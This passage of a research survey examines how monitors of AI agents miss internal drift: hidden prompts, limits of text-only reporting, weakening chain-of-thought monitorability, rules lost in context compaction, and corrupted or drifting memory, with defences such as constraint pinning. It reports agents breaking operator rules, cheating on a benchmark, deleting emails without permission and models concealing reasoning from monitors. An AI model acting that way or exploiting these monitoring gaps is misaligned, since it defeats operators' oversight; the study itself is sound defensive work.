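The guarantee can fail if the model passes a list of numbers to its next step instead of a token. Liu and colleagues consider feedback of the form $u(t) = Ky(t)$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix, and prove that for some choices of $K$ and $\phi$ the monitor cannot work out the starting state or the current one. Their proof constructs a system whose state never leaves a certain region and whose visible output is the same for every state in that region, so the output stays constant however the state changes. This existence proof shows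 that such feedback can hide the state, but not that it does so in every model.

The other way is a hidden prompt. Liu and colleagues add a slot $x_0$ at the head of the window, which the user can't see and which never drops out:

$$x_0(t+1) = h(x_0(t)) + g(y(t)).$$

The function $h$ determines what the slot keeps from its old content, and $g$ determines what it takes from the model's latest scores. Different choices of $h$ and $g$ give the four kinds of hidden prompt or memory in the table below. No theorem covers these cases, so Liu and colleagues tested them on two open models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B.

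The visible prompts were sentences from a collection of film reviews, and there were 100 candidates for the content of a fixed slot. For the two memories, the observer knew the slot's initial content but not $m$, a setting with 20 possible values that determines how many of the top-scoring tokens go into the memory. The models always output the highest-scoring token. Each percentage is the share of all candidates that fall in the largest group producing identical text.

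| Content of the hidden slot | Changes during writing? | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | No | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens | No | 70% | 15% |
| A blend of the $m$ top-scoring tokens from the last step | Yes, replaced at each step | 80% | 30% |
| A running average of such blends | Yes, with a fading trace of all earlier steps | Also not observable | Also not observable |

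These groups did not break up even when the observer read 100 tokens. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a single token could in principle distinguish 100 candidates, but the information is lost when the model turns its scores into a choice. A hidden token may raise the score of one word and lower that of another, but if the same word still scores highest, the text doesn't change. Liu and colleagues found that each hidden prompt led to its own sequence of internal vectors, even where the text was identical. A monitor with access to the exact scores could therefore have told the prompts apart.

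Internal drift is harder to detect from text when the model always chooses the top-scoring token. If it samples tokens instead, a small change in the scores alters how often each one appears, and an observer who can repeat the run many times may notice. Liu and colleagues left sampling to future work.

How much the output reveals also depends on the visible prompt. For GPT-2 with a hidden token, Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the prompt that best separated 1,000 candidates. The resulting prompt did better than every handwritten prompt they tried, including a direct request to print the first token, and cut the largest group of candidates with identical text to about ten. But no user could type it, because it consists of continuous vectors instead of words. It also worked less well against the two memories. Whether any prompt could separate all the candidates is still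 unknown.

None of these percentages is an estimate for a current agent, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023, and a real system prompt is far longer than one token. But a model of any age that turns many scores into one word can lose a difference in this way. Liu and colleagues also showed that whoever controls the hidden slot can make a model write ordinary text at first and harmful text later.

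### What plays the part of the hidden prompt in an agent

Part of an agent's state is text in the context window that the model did not write, including the system prompt, instruction files, retrieved memories and tool results. The system prompt and instruction files resemble the fixed slot, because the harness reloads them at every call and they never drop out. A monitor that logs only tool calls will record that the agent opened a file of notes, but not what the notes contained.

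Compaction is closer to the running average. In the model that Liu and colleagues analyse, an unknown token affects the window directly for at most $c$ steps. With compaction, the harness may later summarise its own summary along with newer text, so an error in the first summary can survive long after the passage it misrepresents has left the window. If the monitor doesn't receive the summaries, waiting will not make the whole window visible to it, because part of the window is always summary.

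Unretrieved memory entries and the weights lie outside the window, so even a perfect reconstruction of the context does not reveal them.

Whoever runs the harness can log the exact text sent to the model at each call, including the system prompt, tool results and summaries. The monitor can then read the context directly and doesn't need the theorem. An outside customer of an agent service usually can't log that text and has to infer the context from what the service returns.

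### The most that a reader could infer

The tests on hidden prompts checked whether two texts were identical. More often, a hidden state changes the text by making some words slightly more likely. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) measured how much a reader can infer about the hidden state in such cases, using an experiment in which the true state was known at every token.

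Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. At every token, Jerpelea pushed the model's activations in one of eight fixed directions, one for each hidden state. The directions had no obvious connection to the text's subject. From one token to the next, the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average.

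The "optimal observer" is a Bayesian filter that knows the switching probabilities and the exact probability of every token under each state. It keeps a belief $b_t(j)$, the probability that the state at token $t$ is $j$, and updates it by

$$b_t(j) \propto P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}.$$

The sum adjusts the previous belief for a possible switch, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The filter then multiplies the result by $P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability that the writer in state $j$ would produce the observed token, and rescales the eight numbers to add up to 1. If the token is equally likely in every state, it provides no evidence about the state, so only the switching probabilities change the belief.

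The optimal observer, which knows exactly how the writer works, identified the correct state at 76.2% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No reader who has seen only the text up to that point can do better on average, because the observer already uses all the information in it.

A rough calculation suggests why the state often changed before the text had identified it. Jerpelea estimates that each token carried about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Twenty tokens therefore supply between 1 and 2 nats, but identifying one of eight equally likely states takes $\ln 8$, or about 2.1 nats.

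Internal drift is easier to detect in this respect because it lasts. At the same rate of evidence, about 20 to 40 tokens would supply 2.1 nats about a state that never switched, and further tokens would add more. But that rate assumes that the state affects ordinary text. If a wrong note doesn't change the probability of any word until its trigger condition occurs, the text before then provides no evidence, even to the optimal observer.

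Jerpelea also trained a small language model, with 110 million parameters, on the text alone. This reader model had no steering and no access to the writer's activations. A linear readout of its internal state correctly identified the writer's hidden state 57.7% of the time, about three quarters of the optimal observer's score. A similar model, trained on text in which the state jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, still reached about 52%. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from how each state affects the wording, and a smaller part from the order in which states tend to follow one another.

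A monitor that reads an agent's text has less information than either the optimal observer or the trained reader. It rarely has the probability of each word under the drifted state, because nobody knows in advance what that state will be, and it seldom has thousands of documents from an agent that has drifted in the same way. The optimal observer's score is an upper limit on the monitor's performance, and the trained reader's score shows that a practical method may fall well below that limit.

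### What text-only reporting leaves out

When different internal states produce the same text, the monitor needs another source of information. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) call a system's reporting "text-only" if the supervisor receives only the final response, without token probabilities, a structured record of the sources behind a claim, or any trace of how the system arrived at its answer. They study fabricated answers, not drift, but the supervisor's problem has the same form, because a model that knows something and a model that is inventing it can write the same sentence.

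The first theorem concerns a model that sees only the question. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. Because the question is the same in both cases, the model's probabilities of answering and of declining are also the same, and they can't both be above one half. Giving the model search results removes this obstacle, but the second theorem concerns another. If the supervisor lacks the resources to check an answer, true and invented versions of it receive the same reward, so training on that reward can't teach the model to treat them differently.

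Adding supervisors doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on, because none of them can recover a distinction that an earlier one never received. This applies to any agent monitor that works from another monitor's summary, unless it goes back to the original record.

These theorems assume that the two responses are identical and that checking them takes too many resources. They don't establish how often these conditions hold, and the experiments suggest that text usually contains some information. Mason and Anand put 200 questions, half of which had no correct answer, to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They scored signals by AUC, the chance that a signal ranks a correct and a fabricated answer in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing. Response length alone scored 0.63, because fabrications tended to be longer. The models' stated confidence scored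 only 0.28 to 0.36, because they were most confident when fabricating, but a monitor could reverse this signal and score 0.64 to 0.72.

Token-level entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, did better, at 0.757. Mason and Anand then assumed a supervisor that can check only some answers and replaces any fabrication it finds with a refusal. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable.

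| Share of answers checked | Chosen by response length | Chosen by token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Entropy gives a consistent but modest gain of 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. For citations, the signal was reversed because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones. The tests on hidden prompts showed that token probabilities can distinguish states that the chosen words do not, but monitoring still requires knowing what a given pattern of probabilities means.

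### Written reasoning as an extra output

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. The chain of thought is also in the model's context window while the model is working on its answer, so a monitor that doesn't receive it has an incomplete record of that context.

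Many monitors don't see a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of its tokens, but not the raw text. Anthropic offered a choice between fuller and summarised displays, and its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary may leave out the sentence in which the model relied on an old note.

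How much the full text would add depends on the task. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* by adding a hint to a problem, a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. If the model gave the suggested answer with the hint but a different answer without it, the model had relied on the hint. A monitor then had to detect this reliance from only the run with the hint. Similarly, when an agent has a stale note in its context, a monitor sees the answer but not what the agent would have done without the note.

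Ferreira and colleagues compared versions of a small, one-billion-parameter model trained to reason in different ways. One wrote out its steps, and another answered immediately. Others used latent reasoning, in which the model feeds vectors back into itself instead of writing words. Latent reasoning resembles the non-verbal feedback for which Liu and colleagues proved that observability can fail. The table gives average AUC scores for monitors trained to read either the text or the activations. The text includes reasoning only in the first row.

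| How the model reasons | Maths, from text | Maths, from activations | Question answering, from text | Question answering, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its steps | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Uses vectors (a method called CODI) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Answers immediately | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

In maths, written reasoning made the text about as informative as the activations, but in everyday question answering it gave the text monitor no advantage. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this difference to contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. In maths, the model's answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time when it relied on a hint and 4% of the time when it did not. In question answering, the model could write a plausible argument for whatever the hint suggested, and its reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only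 26% of cases where it relied on a hint, compared with 7% where it did not. To test this explanation, the researchers forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from other questions, and the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

These results come from a single small model that the researchers had trained to follow hints, so the exact scores may not carry over to larger agents, though the explanation is more likely to. If an agent is reconciling accounts, a corrupted memory may produce a visible contradiction between its calculation and its entry. When the agent is choosing a supplier or editing an argument, many lines of reasoning could support the same decision, so it can justify on other grounds a choice that came from the corrupted memory.

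Reading the activations worked best in most of the comparisons. With a second vector-based method, SIM-CoT, however, the activations were no more informative than the answer text in question answering. When Ferreira and colleagues tested the monitors on a different set from the question-answering data used to train them, scores for the vector-based models fell sharply, by 0.17 for CODI's activations and 0.25 for SIM-CoT's. A monitor with access to internal state therefore still needs to be checked when the agent's tasks change.

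Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that would make it less informative: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what the written steps contain. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity, which predict text better before any further training, tend to be better at reasoning without writing, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

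*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that links lower perplexity to more reasoning without visible steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, describes how several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

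An agent that doesn't need to write out its reasoning steps could act on a changed memory without mentioning it. If the agent can control its written reasoning, it could also give the same explanation as before the change. Upgrading the model may therefore make its written reasoning less informative, even if the harness logs all of it.

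## Changes in the agent's context and stored memory

An agent's context and stored memory change with almost every task. Several experiments from 2026 measured how an agent's behaviour changes when part of either disappears or becomes wrong.

### How a rule disappears during compaction

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction works in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. After each turn, the harness checks whether the number of tokens used has reached a threshold. If it has, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far, then starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out.

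Harnesses usually compact an agent's context when the window is 90–95% full, but *Slipstream* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting after only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads, because models reason less well over long contexts. A long-running agent may therefore go through many compactions.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a company's assistant that has loaded a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. The rule came from a policy document, so it is in the conversation rather than the system prompt. When a user asks the assistant to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, it refuses. It then reads files and calls tools until the harness compacts the context. The summary records the state of the work but omits the rule. When the user asks again, the assistant sends the contract.

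The summary still serves its main purpose, which is to let the agent continue working. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, which doesn't include prohibitions. The task state also tends to be stored outside the summary. If a summary omits a detail of half-written code, the agent can reopen the file, but a rule that a user typed once may not be recorded anywhere else.

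Until someone makes a request that the rule forbids, an agent that has lost the rule has little reason to act differently from one that still has it. Both can read files, fix code and write to colleagues, and a monitor would find all of this acceptable. The forbidden request is the trigger condition. Chen measures the effect of compaction at exactly that point, as

$$\Delta = v(M, [C(H); r]) - v(M, [H; r]).$$

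Here $H$ is the history that contains the rule, $C(H)$ is the same history after compaction, $r$ is the forbidden request, and $v$ is the probability that the model $M$ breaks the rule. The model and the request are the same in both terms, so compaction alone causes the difference. The difference could be zero for most other requests.

### Nine rules before and after compaction

Chen built nine tasks to estimate this quantity. Each session starts with a rule, continues with enough ordinary work to exceed the compaction budget, and ends with a request that the agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company, so the main result doesn't depend on another model's judgement. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes,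 or 189 per condition.

No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the session never stated the rule, the rate was 47%. By this measure, compaction removed about two thirds of the rule's effect.

For five of the models, Chen also had a separate model judge whether the shortened context still contained the rule. This check covered plain compaction and two conditions in which text in the session was meant to push the rule out. In the 90 episodes where the rule survived, the agent never broke it. In the 315 where it was missing, the agent broke it 38% of the time. When three judge models decided by majority vote on 81 episodes of plain compaction, the violation rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

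These figures also show that a monitor can learn little from good behaviour. The agent behaved acceptably in about 285 of these 405 episodes, but the rule was already gone in about 195 (68%) of those 285. All 405 episodes ended with a forbidden request, and a monitor that sees only ordinary requests has even less evidence.

Long contexts can also make models less reliable, so Chen ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, GLM-5.1 never broke the rules in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. When a summary omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to 0%. Deletion therefore explains these violations better than length does, but 5,900 tokens is short for a current agent, so length could still have an effect in much longer sessions.

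The second experiment separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. The table gives violation rates for the five organisational rules, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The summariser affects violations more than the acting model does. The average violation rate is 9% with GLM's summaries and 60% with DeepSeek's. But the acting model matters too, because the same DeepSeek summariser led to violations in 93% of episodes with one agent and 33% with another. This contradicts Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries can change how an agent behaves without changing the agent's own model.

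The kind of rule made a large difference as well.

| Rule | Kind | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Organisational | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Organisational | 62 |
| Send status reports only through the approved channel | Organisational | 43 |
| Buy nothing above $100 | Organisational | 43 |
| Deploy only in one region | Organisational | 33 |
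| Do not delete production data | General safety | 14 |
| Do not read private access keys | General safety | 10 |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | General safety | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logging | General safety | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the organisational rules and 6 for the general safety norms. Training already makes models reluctant to disclose a social security number, whatever the context contains, but they can learn a company's spending limit only from the context. An agent that has lost every rule its operator wrote could therefore still answer a monitor's standard safety questions perfectly.

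Chen deliberately set a tight limit on the length of the summaries, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for deployed agents. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's instruction and by 45 for rules in a memory entry, but it had no effect on rules in the system message, which the harness keeps. The problem isn't confined to Chen's own harness. With LangMem, a widely available component for summarising an agent's context, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95% of 20 runs. GLM broke them in 70%, although it had never done so after plain compaction in the main experiment.

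Chen's repair, constraint pinning, keeps a copy of each rule outside the text that the harness compacts. After every compaction, the harness inserts the copy word for word and checks that the new context still implies the rule. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. In a test with three models, they carried out 99% of permitted requests with pinning and 90% with the rule in an uncompacted context.

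Pinning works only for rules that the harness can extract as a quotable sentence, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody wrote down. It can also fail if the agent believes the rule no longer applies. When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and withdrew the rule, agents violated it in 17% of cases, and marking the pinned copy as the operator's own reduced this only to 10%. The pinned rule and the false message both reach the model as text, and it can't reliably tell which is genuine. Chen therefore argues that operators need a separate channel for changing rules, outside the text the model reads.

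### How many rules survive

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in much longer sessions. They asked an agent to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted at 100,000 tokens. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions.

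The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent disobeyed it by deleting emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived. The 37% is almost exactly Chen's figure, but this may be a coincidence because the tasks and models were different. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary presented the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, so a restated instruction to wait would have conflicted with it.

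Three other measurements of how many rules survive compaction gave very different results. Wang and colleagues placed a single rule at the start of each history of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted 20 real sets of agent instructions to half their length, using a prompt that told the model to keep every safety rule word for word. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction.

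| Study | What the model compacted | Rules kept after one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Short simulated sessions, with summaries of 15 to 300 words | 23% to 88% |
| Wang and colleagues | Long histories with one inserted rule | 17% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Real agent instructions, cut by half | 53% |
| Salle and colleagues | Real coding sessions | 81% |

These percentages don't measure quite the same thing. More than a third of the instructions in the coding sessions described features that the user wanted, which belong in a summary of unfinished work. The rules that Wang and colleagues inserted were unrelated to the surrounding text, and most of their summarisers were fairly small open models. Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any summary that exceeded the length limit, so part of the loss they measured may come from the cut rather than from what the model left out.

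The kind of instruction lost is more consistent across studies. In the coding sessions, compaction lost 6% of feature requirements, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues also found that rules about how to work survived least often. A monitor that checks only whether the agent built the right thing therefore tests only the instructions that compaction is most likely to keep.

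*CliffCompaction* (2026) explains that losses accumulate over repeated compactions because common methods summarise the old summary again each time. In tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one round but only 10% after five. If every round had lost the same share as the first, about 4% would have remained, so the rules that survived the first round were somewhat more durable than the rest.

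Salle and colleagues observed the same trend in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program. Its instructions include three rules against cheating, which prohibit copying the original, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Some of this increase may come from a changing mix of models, since only runs with many compactions contribute to the later averages. The models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.7 rules, and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.5.

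The agents' scores showed little of this. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000, so that compaction happened more often, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as before. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one of the three benchmarks, a test of replicating research papers, but not on ProgramBench, where it was losing almost all of the rules.

A missing rule doesn't always explain a violation. In the ProgramBench runs where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the violation may even cause the omission, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to write it into its summary. The experiments by Chen and by Wang and colleagues are better evidence that deletion causes violations, because they compare the same request before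 and after compaction.

### Errors that build up in stored memory

Similar losses can build up in stored memory when a system rewrites it regularly. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite records that the user likes spicy food, and a later one records that the user loves very spicy food. The agent eventually recommends wings made with one of the world's hottest chillies. Each version is a plausible paraphrase of the one before, so someone who compared only consecutive versions might not object to any of them.

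They measure this kind of drift as

$$\delta(M_T, K) = 1 - \operatorname{sim}(E(M_T), E(K)),$$

where $M_T$ is the memory after $T$ updates, $K$ is what the memory ought to contain, and $E$ turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The measure is easy to compute but crude. A rule that loses the word "never" keeps nearly all its other words, so its vector may move very little although its meaning has reversed.

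If each update to an agent's memory adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total error after $T$ updates is at most $T\varepsilon$. Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unchangeable record of the original observations and correcting the memory against it every $N$ updates. Errors can then build up only between corrections, so the drift stays below about $N\varepsilon$ plus any error the correction leaves behind. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit after 1,000 updates would be 1 without corrections and about 0.02 with a correction every 20 updates. This argument assumes that the correction works and the original record is accurate. Lam and colleagues ran no experiments to test it.

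Researchers disagree about how fast such errors grow. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that they grow faster than linearly with the number of rewrites, because a stored mistake influences what the agent retrieves when it writes the next summary. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) tested 20 rounds of rewriting in one memory system and found only gradual decline. The system's retention of rare facts and its accuracy in answering questions fell by 12–13%. The share of invented content in the entries it wrote started at 27% and didn't rise. The difference may be due to that system's ability to undo its forgetting. *What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts that errors stay roughly constant when a system can go back to the original.

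Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found evidence that the damage comes from the rewriting itself. They gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve and had it turn them into notes. When it wrote the notes in one pass, it continued to solve all 19, but when it revised them after every puzzle, its success rate fell to 53% by the tenth round. The researchers had chosen these puzzles because the model had solved them, which exaggerates the fall. In a repetition with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5%, still a substantial drop. (These notes held strategies learned from experience, which raise further questions of their own.)

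A lost fact is easier to notice than a lost rule. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) stored 2,000 facts about drugs in Claude's context, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 correctly and said that it no longer had the information for the other 12. A user who gets that second kind of answer knows that information has been lost. But nobody asks an agent to recite a prohibition before each action, so an agent that has lost one isn't prompted to report the loss.

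### Accurate memories that change tool calls

Stored memory can affect an agent's work even when every entry is true. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that apply a user's personal preferences to professional tasks. In one example, the memory records that the user skims novels. When the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, the agent sets the tool's validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

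The benchmark has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five personal traits and seven professional fields. The traits include impatience, thrift and tolerance of risk, and the fields include healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario fixes the tool, so the benchmark measures changes in the tool's settings and doesn't test whether memories also change which tool an agent picks.

One experiment compared runs of each scenario with no personal memories, with neutral ones, and with ones that expressed a particular trait. The degradation rate is $r = |D|/|P^*|$, where $P^*$ is the set of settings that matter for the task and $D$ is the subset whose values were worse than in the run without memories. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that expressed the trait.

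These are worst-case figures, because an automated process revised each scenario up to four times to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. The memories also often shared words with the tool's settings. To test how much the shared wording mattered, Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios that involved the same trait. The excess over neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, so wording explains only part of the effect. Nobody has measured how often the effect occurs with real users' memories.

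The effect also appeared when three common memory systems controlled what was stored and retrieved. These systems often dropped the context in which the user had expressed a preference, so a remark about holidays or novels reached the model as a general instruction. An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as having settings that could shift in this way. The researchers caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. One affected setting was whether a code repository is private or public.

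Even a monitor that logs tool-call arguments would record only "quick", a valid value and the right one in many tasks. Reading the memory may not help either, because the entry about novels is accurate and the user may be happy for the agent to keep it. Whether this counts as internal drift depends on what the approved baseline allows a preference to influence.

Two defences against irrelevant memories had mixed results. An instruction to ignore them reduced GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 for neutral memories. A filter meant to remove irrelevant memories before they reached the model caught every harmful one in the benchmark, where personal and professional matters are clearly separate. In 50 harder cases, where some personal facts were relevant to the task, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

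### Reading context and memory directly

Reading the agent's state directly avoids much of this guesswork, but each method detects only some kinds of change. A difference log records every addition, edit and deletion. Provenance data shows who or what wrote an entry, and from which source. An unchangeable ledger keeps the original messages and observations for comparison with the current memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a study of how to repair an agent's memory, distinguishes four kinds of fault that show how these records complement one another.

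| Fault | Difference log | Provenance | Comparison with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted entry: "prefers black shoes" becomes "prefers red shoes" | Contains the edit, if the entry was once correct | Identifies the step that wrote it | Reveals the error |
| Stale entry: an old preference stays active after the user has changed it | Contains nothing, because the fault is a missing change | Looks normal, since the entry was once valid | Reveals the newer statement |
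| Wrong user: the entry describes someone else | Contains a new entry, which may look ordinary | Reveals that nothing in this user's history produced it | Finds no matching statement |
| Summary drift: a rewrite distorts the original | Contains the edit, among many routine ones | Looks normal, since the usual process wrote it | Reveals the error |

Comparison with the ledger is the most informative of these, but it takes the most work because a person or program has to judge whether two differently worded texts agree. It can't detect a statement that was already false when it was recorded in the ledger. An agent can also have difficulty using its own records. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, the agents' scores didn't improve.

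A monitor needs the text from before and after compaction to find out whether anything was dropped. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) expresses this as a condition on two logs. If one part of the system sends $R_t$, and $T$ is the processing that is supposed to happen on the way, the next part should receive $S_{t+1} = T(R_t)$. A log of only one side can't reveal a violation. The conversations analysed in the paper had no separate logs of what each side sent and received, so it couldn't test whether its measures detect real faults. Even with two perfect logs, compaction is hard to check because a summary is meant to differ from the original, and the monitor has to decide which differences matter.

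For rules, a monitor can run a narrower check of whether each one is still in the context. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a system that labels the safety rules in an agent's instructions and keeps them unchanged during compaction. It then searches the result for each rule's key phrase and restores any missing rules, or reports the context as unsafe if there is no room for them. The system kept 96% of rules over five rounds of compaction. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy rules from the user's messages into a separate list, which captured 90–95% of them. Adding the list to the compacted context raised the share of test questions on which a model followed the rule from about 54% to 93–96%. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

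Both systems protect only the rules they recognise. Many safety rules are phrased as statements of fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", with no "must" or "never". About half of the safety sentences in a sample from US drug labels took this form. When Zerhoudi and colleagues phrased 50 rules this way, a search for typical rule words found none of them, and GPT-5.4-mini recognised 62%. Asking the model instead whether some action would become unsafe without the sentence raised this to 90%. Wang and colleagues' list covers only what users type, so it would miss a rule that arrives in a policy document.

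A rule can also remain in a form too weak to protect anyone. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted a rule as preserved if its key words were still there, but two people who checked a sample of these preserved rules judged 28% to be weaker than the originals, usually because a qualifier was missing. Even an intact rule can be ineffective, as in the two inbox sessions where the instruction was still in place.

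Checks on what enters memory also have limits. Lam and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any new entry that contradicts a protected set of core facts. The gate slows the agent down and may reject a legitimate change, such as a user's new address. Lam and colleagues also list malicious records as one way memory fails. Such a record can have no effect until the agent retrieves it. Before then, someone could find it only by reading the memory store, and only if the record looks suspicious by itself.

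Some entries are harmful only in combination. Suppose a company's protected rule is that contractors must not see customer data. One new entry states that contractors may read the test database, and another states that the test database is a nightly copy of the customer database. Neither entry contradicts the rule by itself, so a gate that compares each entry only with the core facts would admit both, and the agent could then give a contractor access to every customer's details. To catch this, the gate would have to check entries against one another. A store the size of Alzahrani's research agent's, with 1,627 memory files, has about 1.3 million pairs and more than 700 million groups of three to check.

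## Changes in behaviour learned from experience

Besides facts and rules, a long-running agent can carry forward lessons about how to work. The agent may store these lessons as text, or a training process may write them into its weights. Either way, the lessons change the agent's policy, meaning which actions it tends to choose in a given situation. Operators usually want this change because it is how the agent gets better at its job.

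### Learning through context and through weights

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn through stored text. The harness retrieves relevant lessons from memory and places them beside each new task. After the task, the agent condenses what happened into another lesson and stores it. The weights never change, but the policy does, because the agent now sees different lessons beside the same task.

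An agent can also learn from experience by updating its weights. Systems that do this during use often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. With reinforcement learning, for example, the agent attempts a task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above average.

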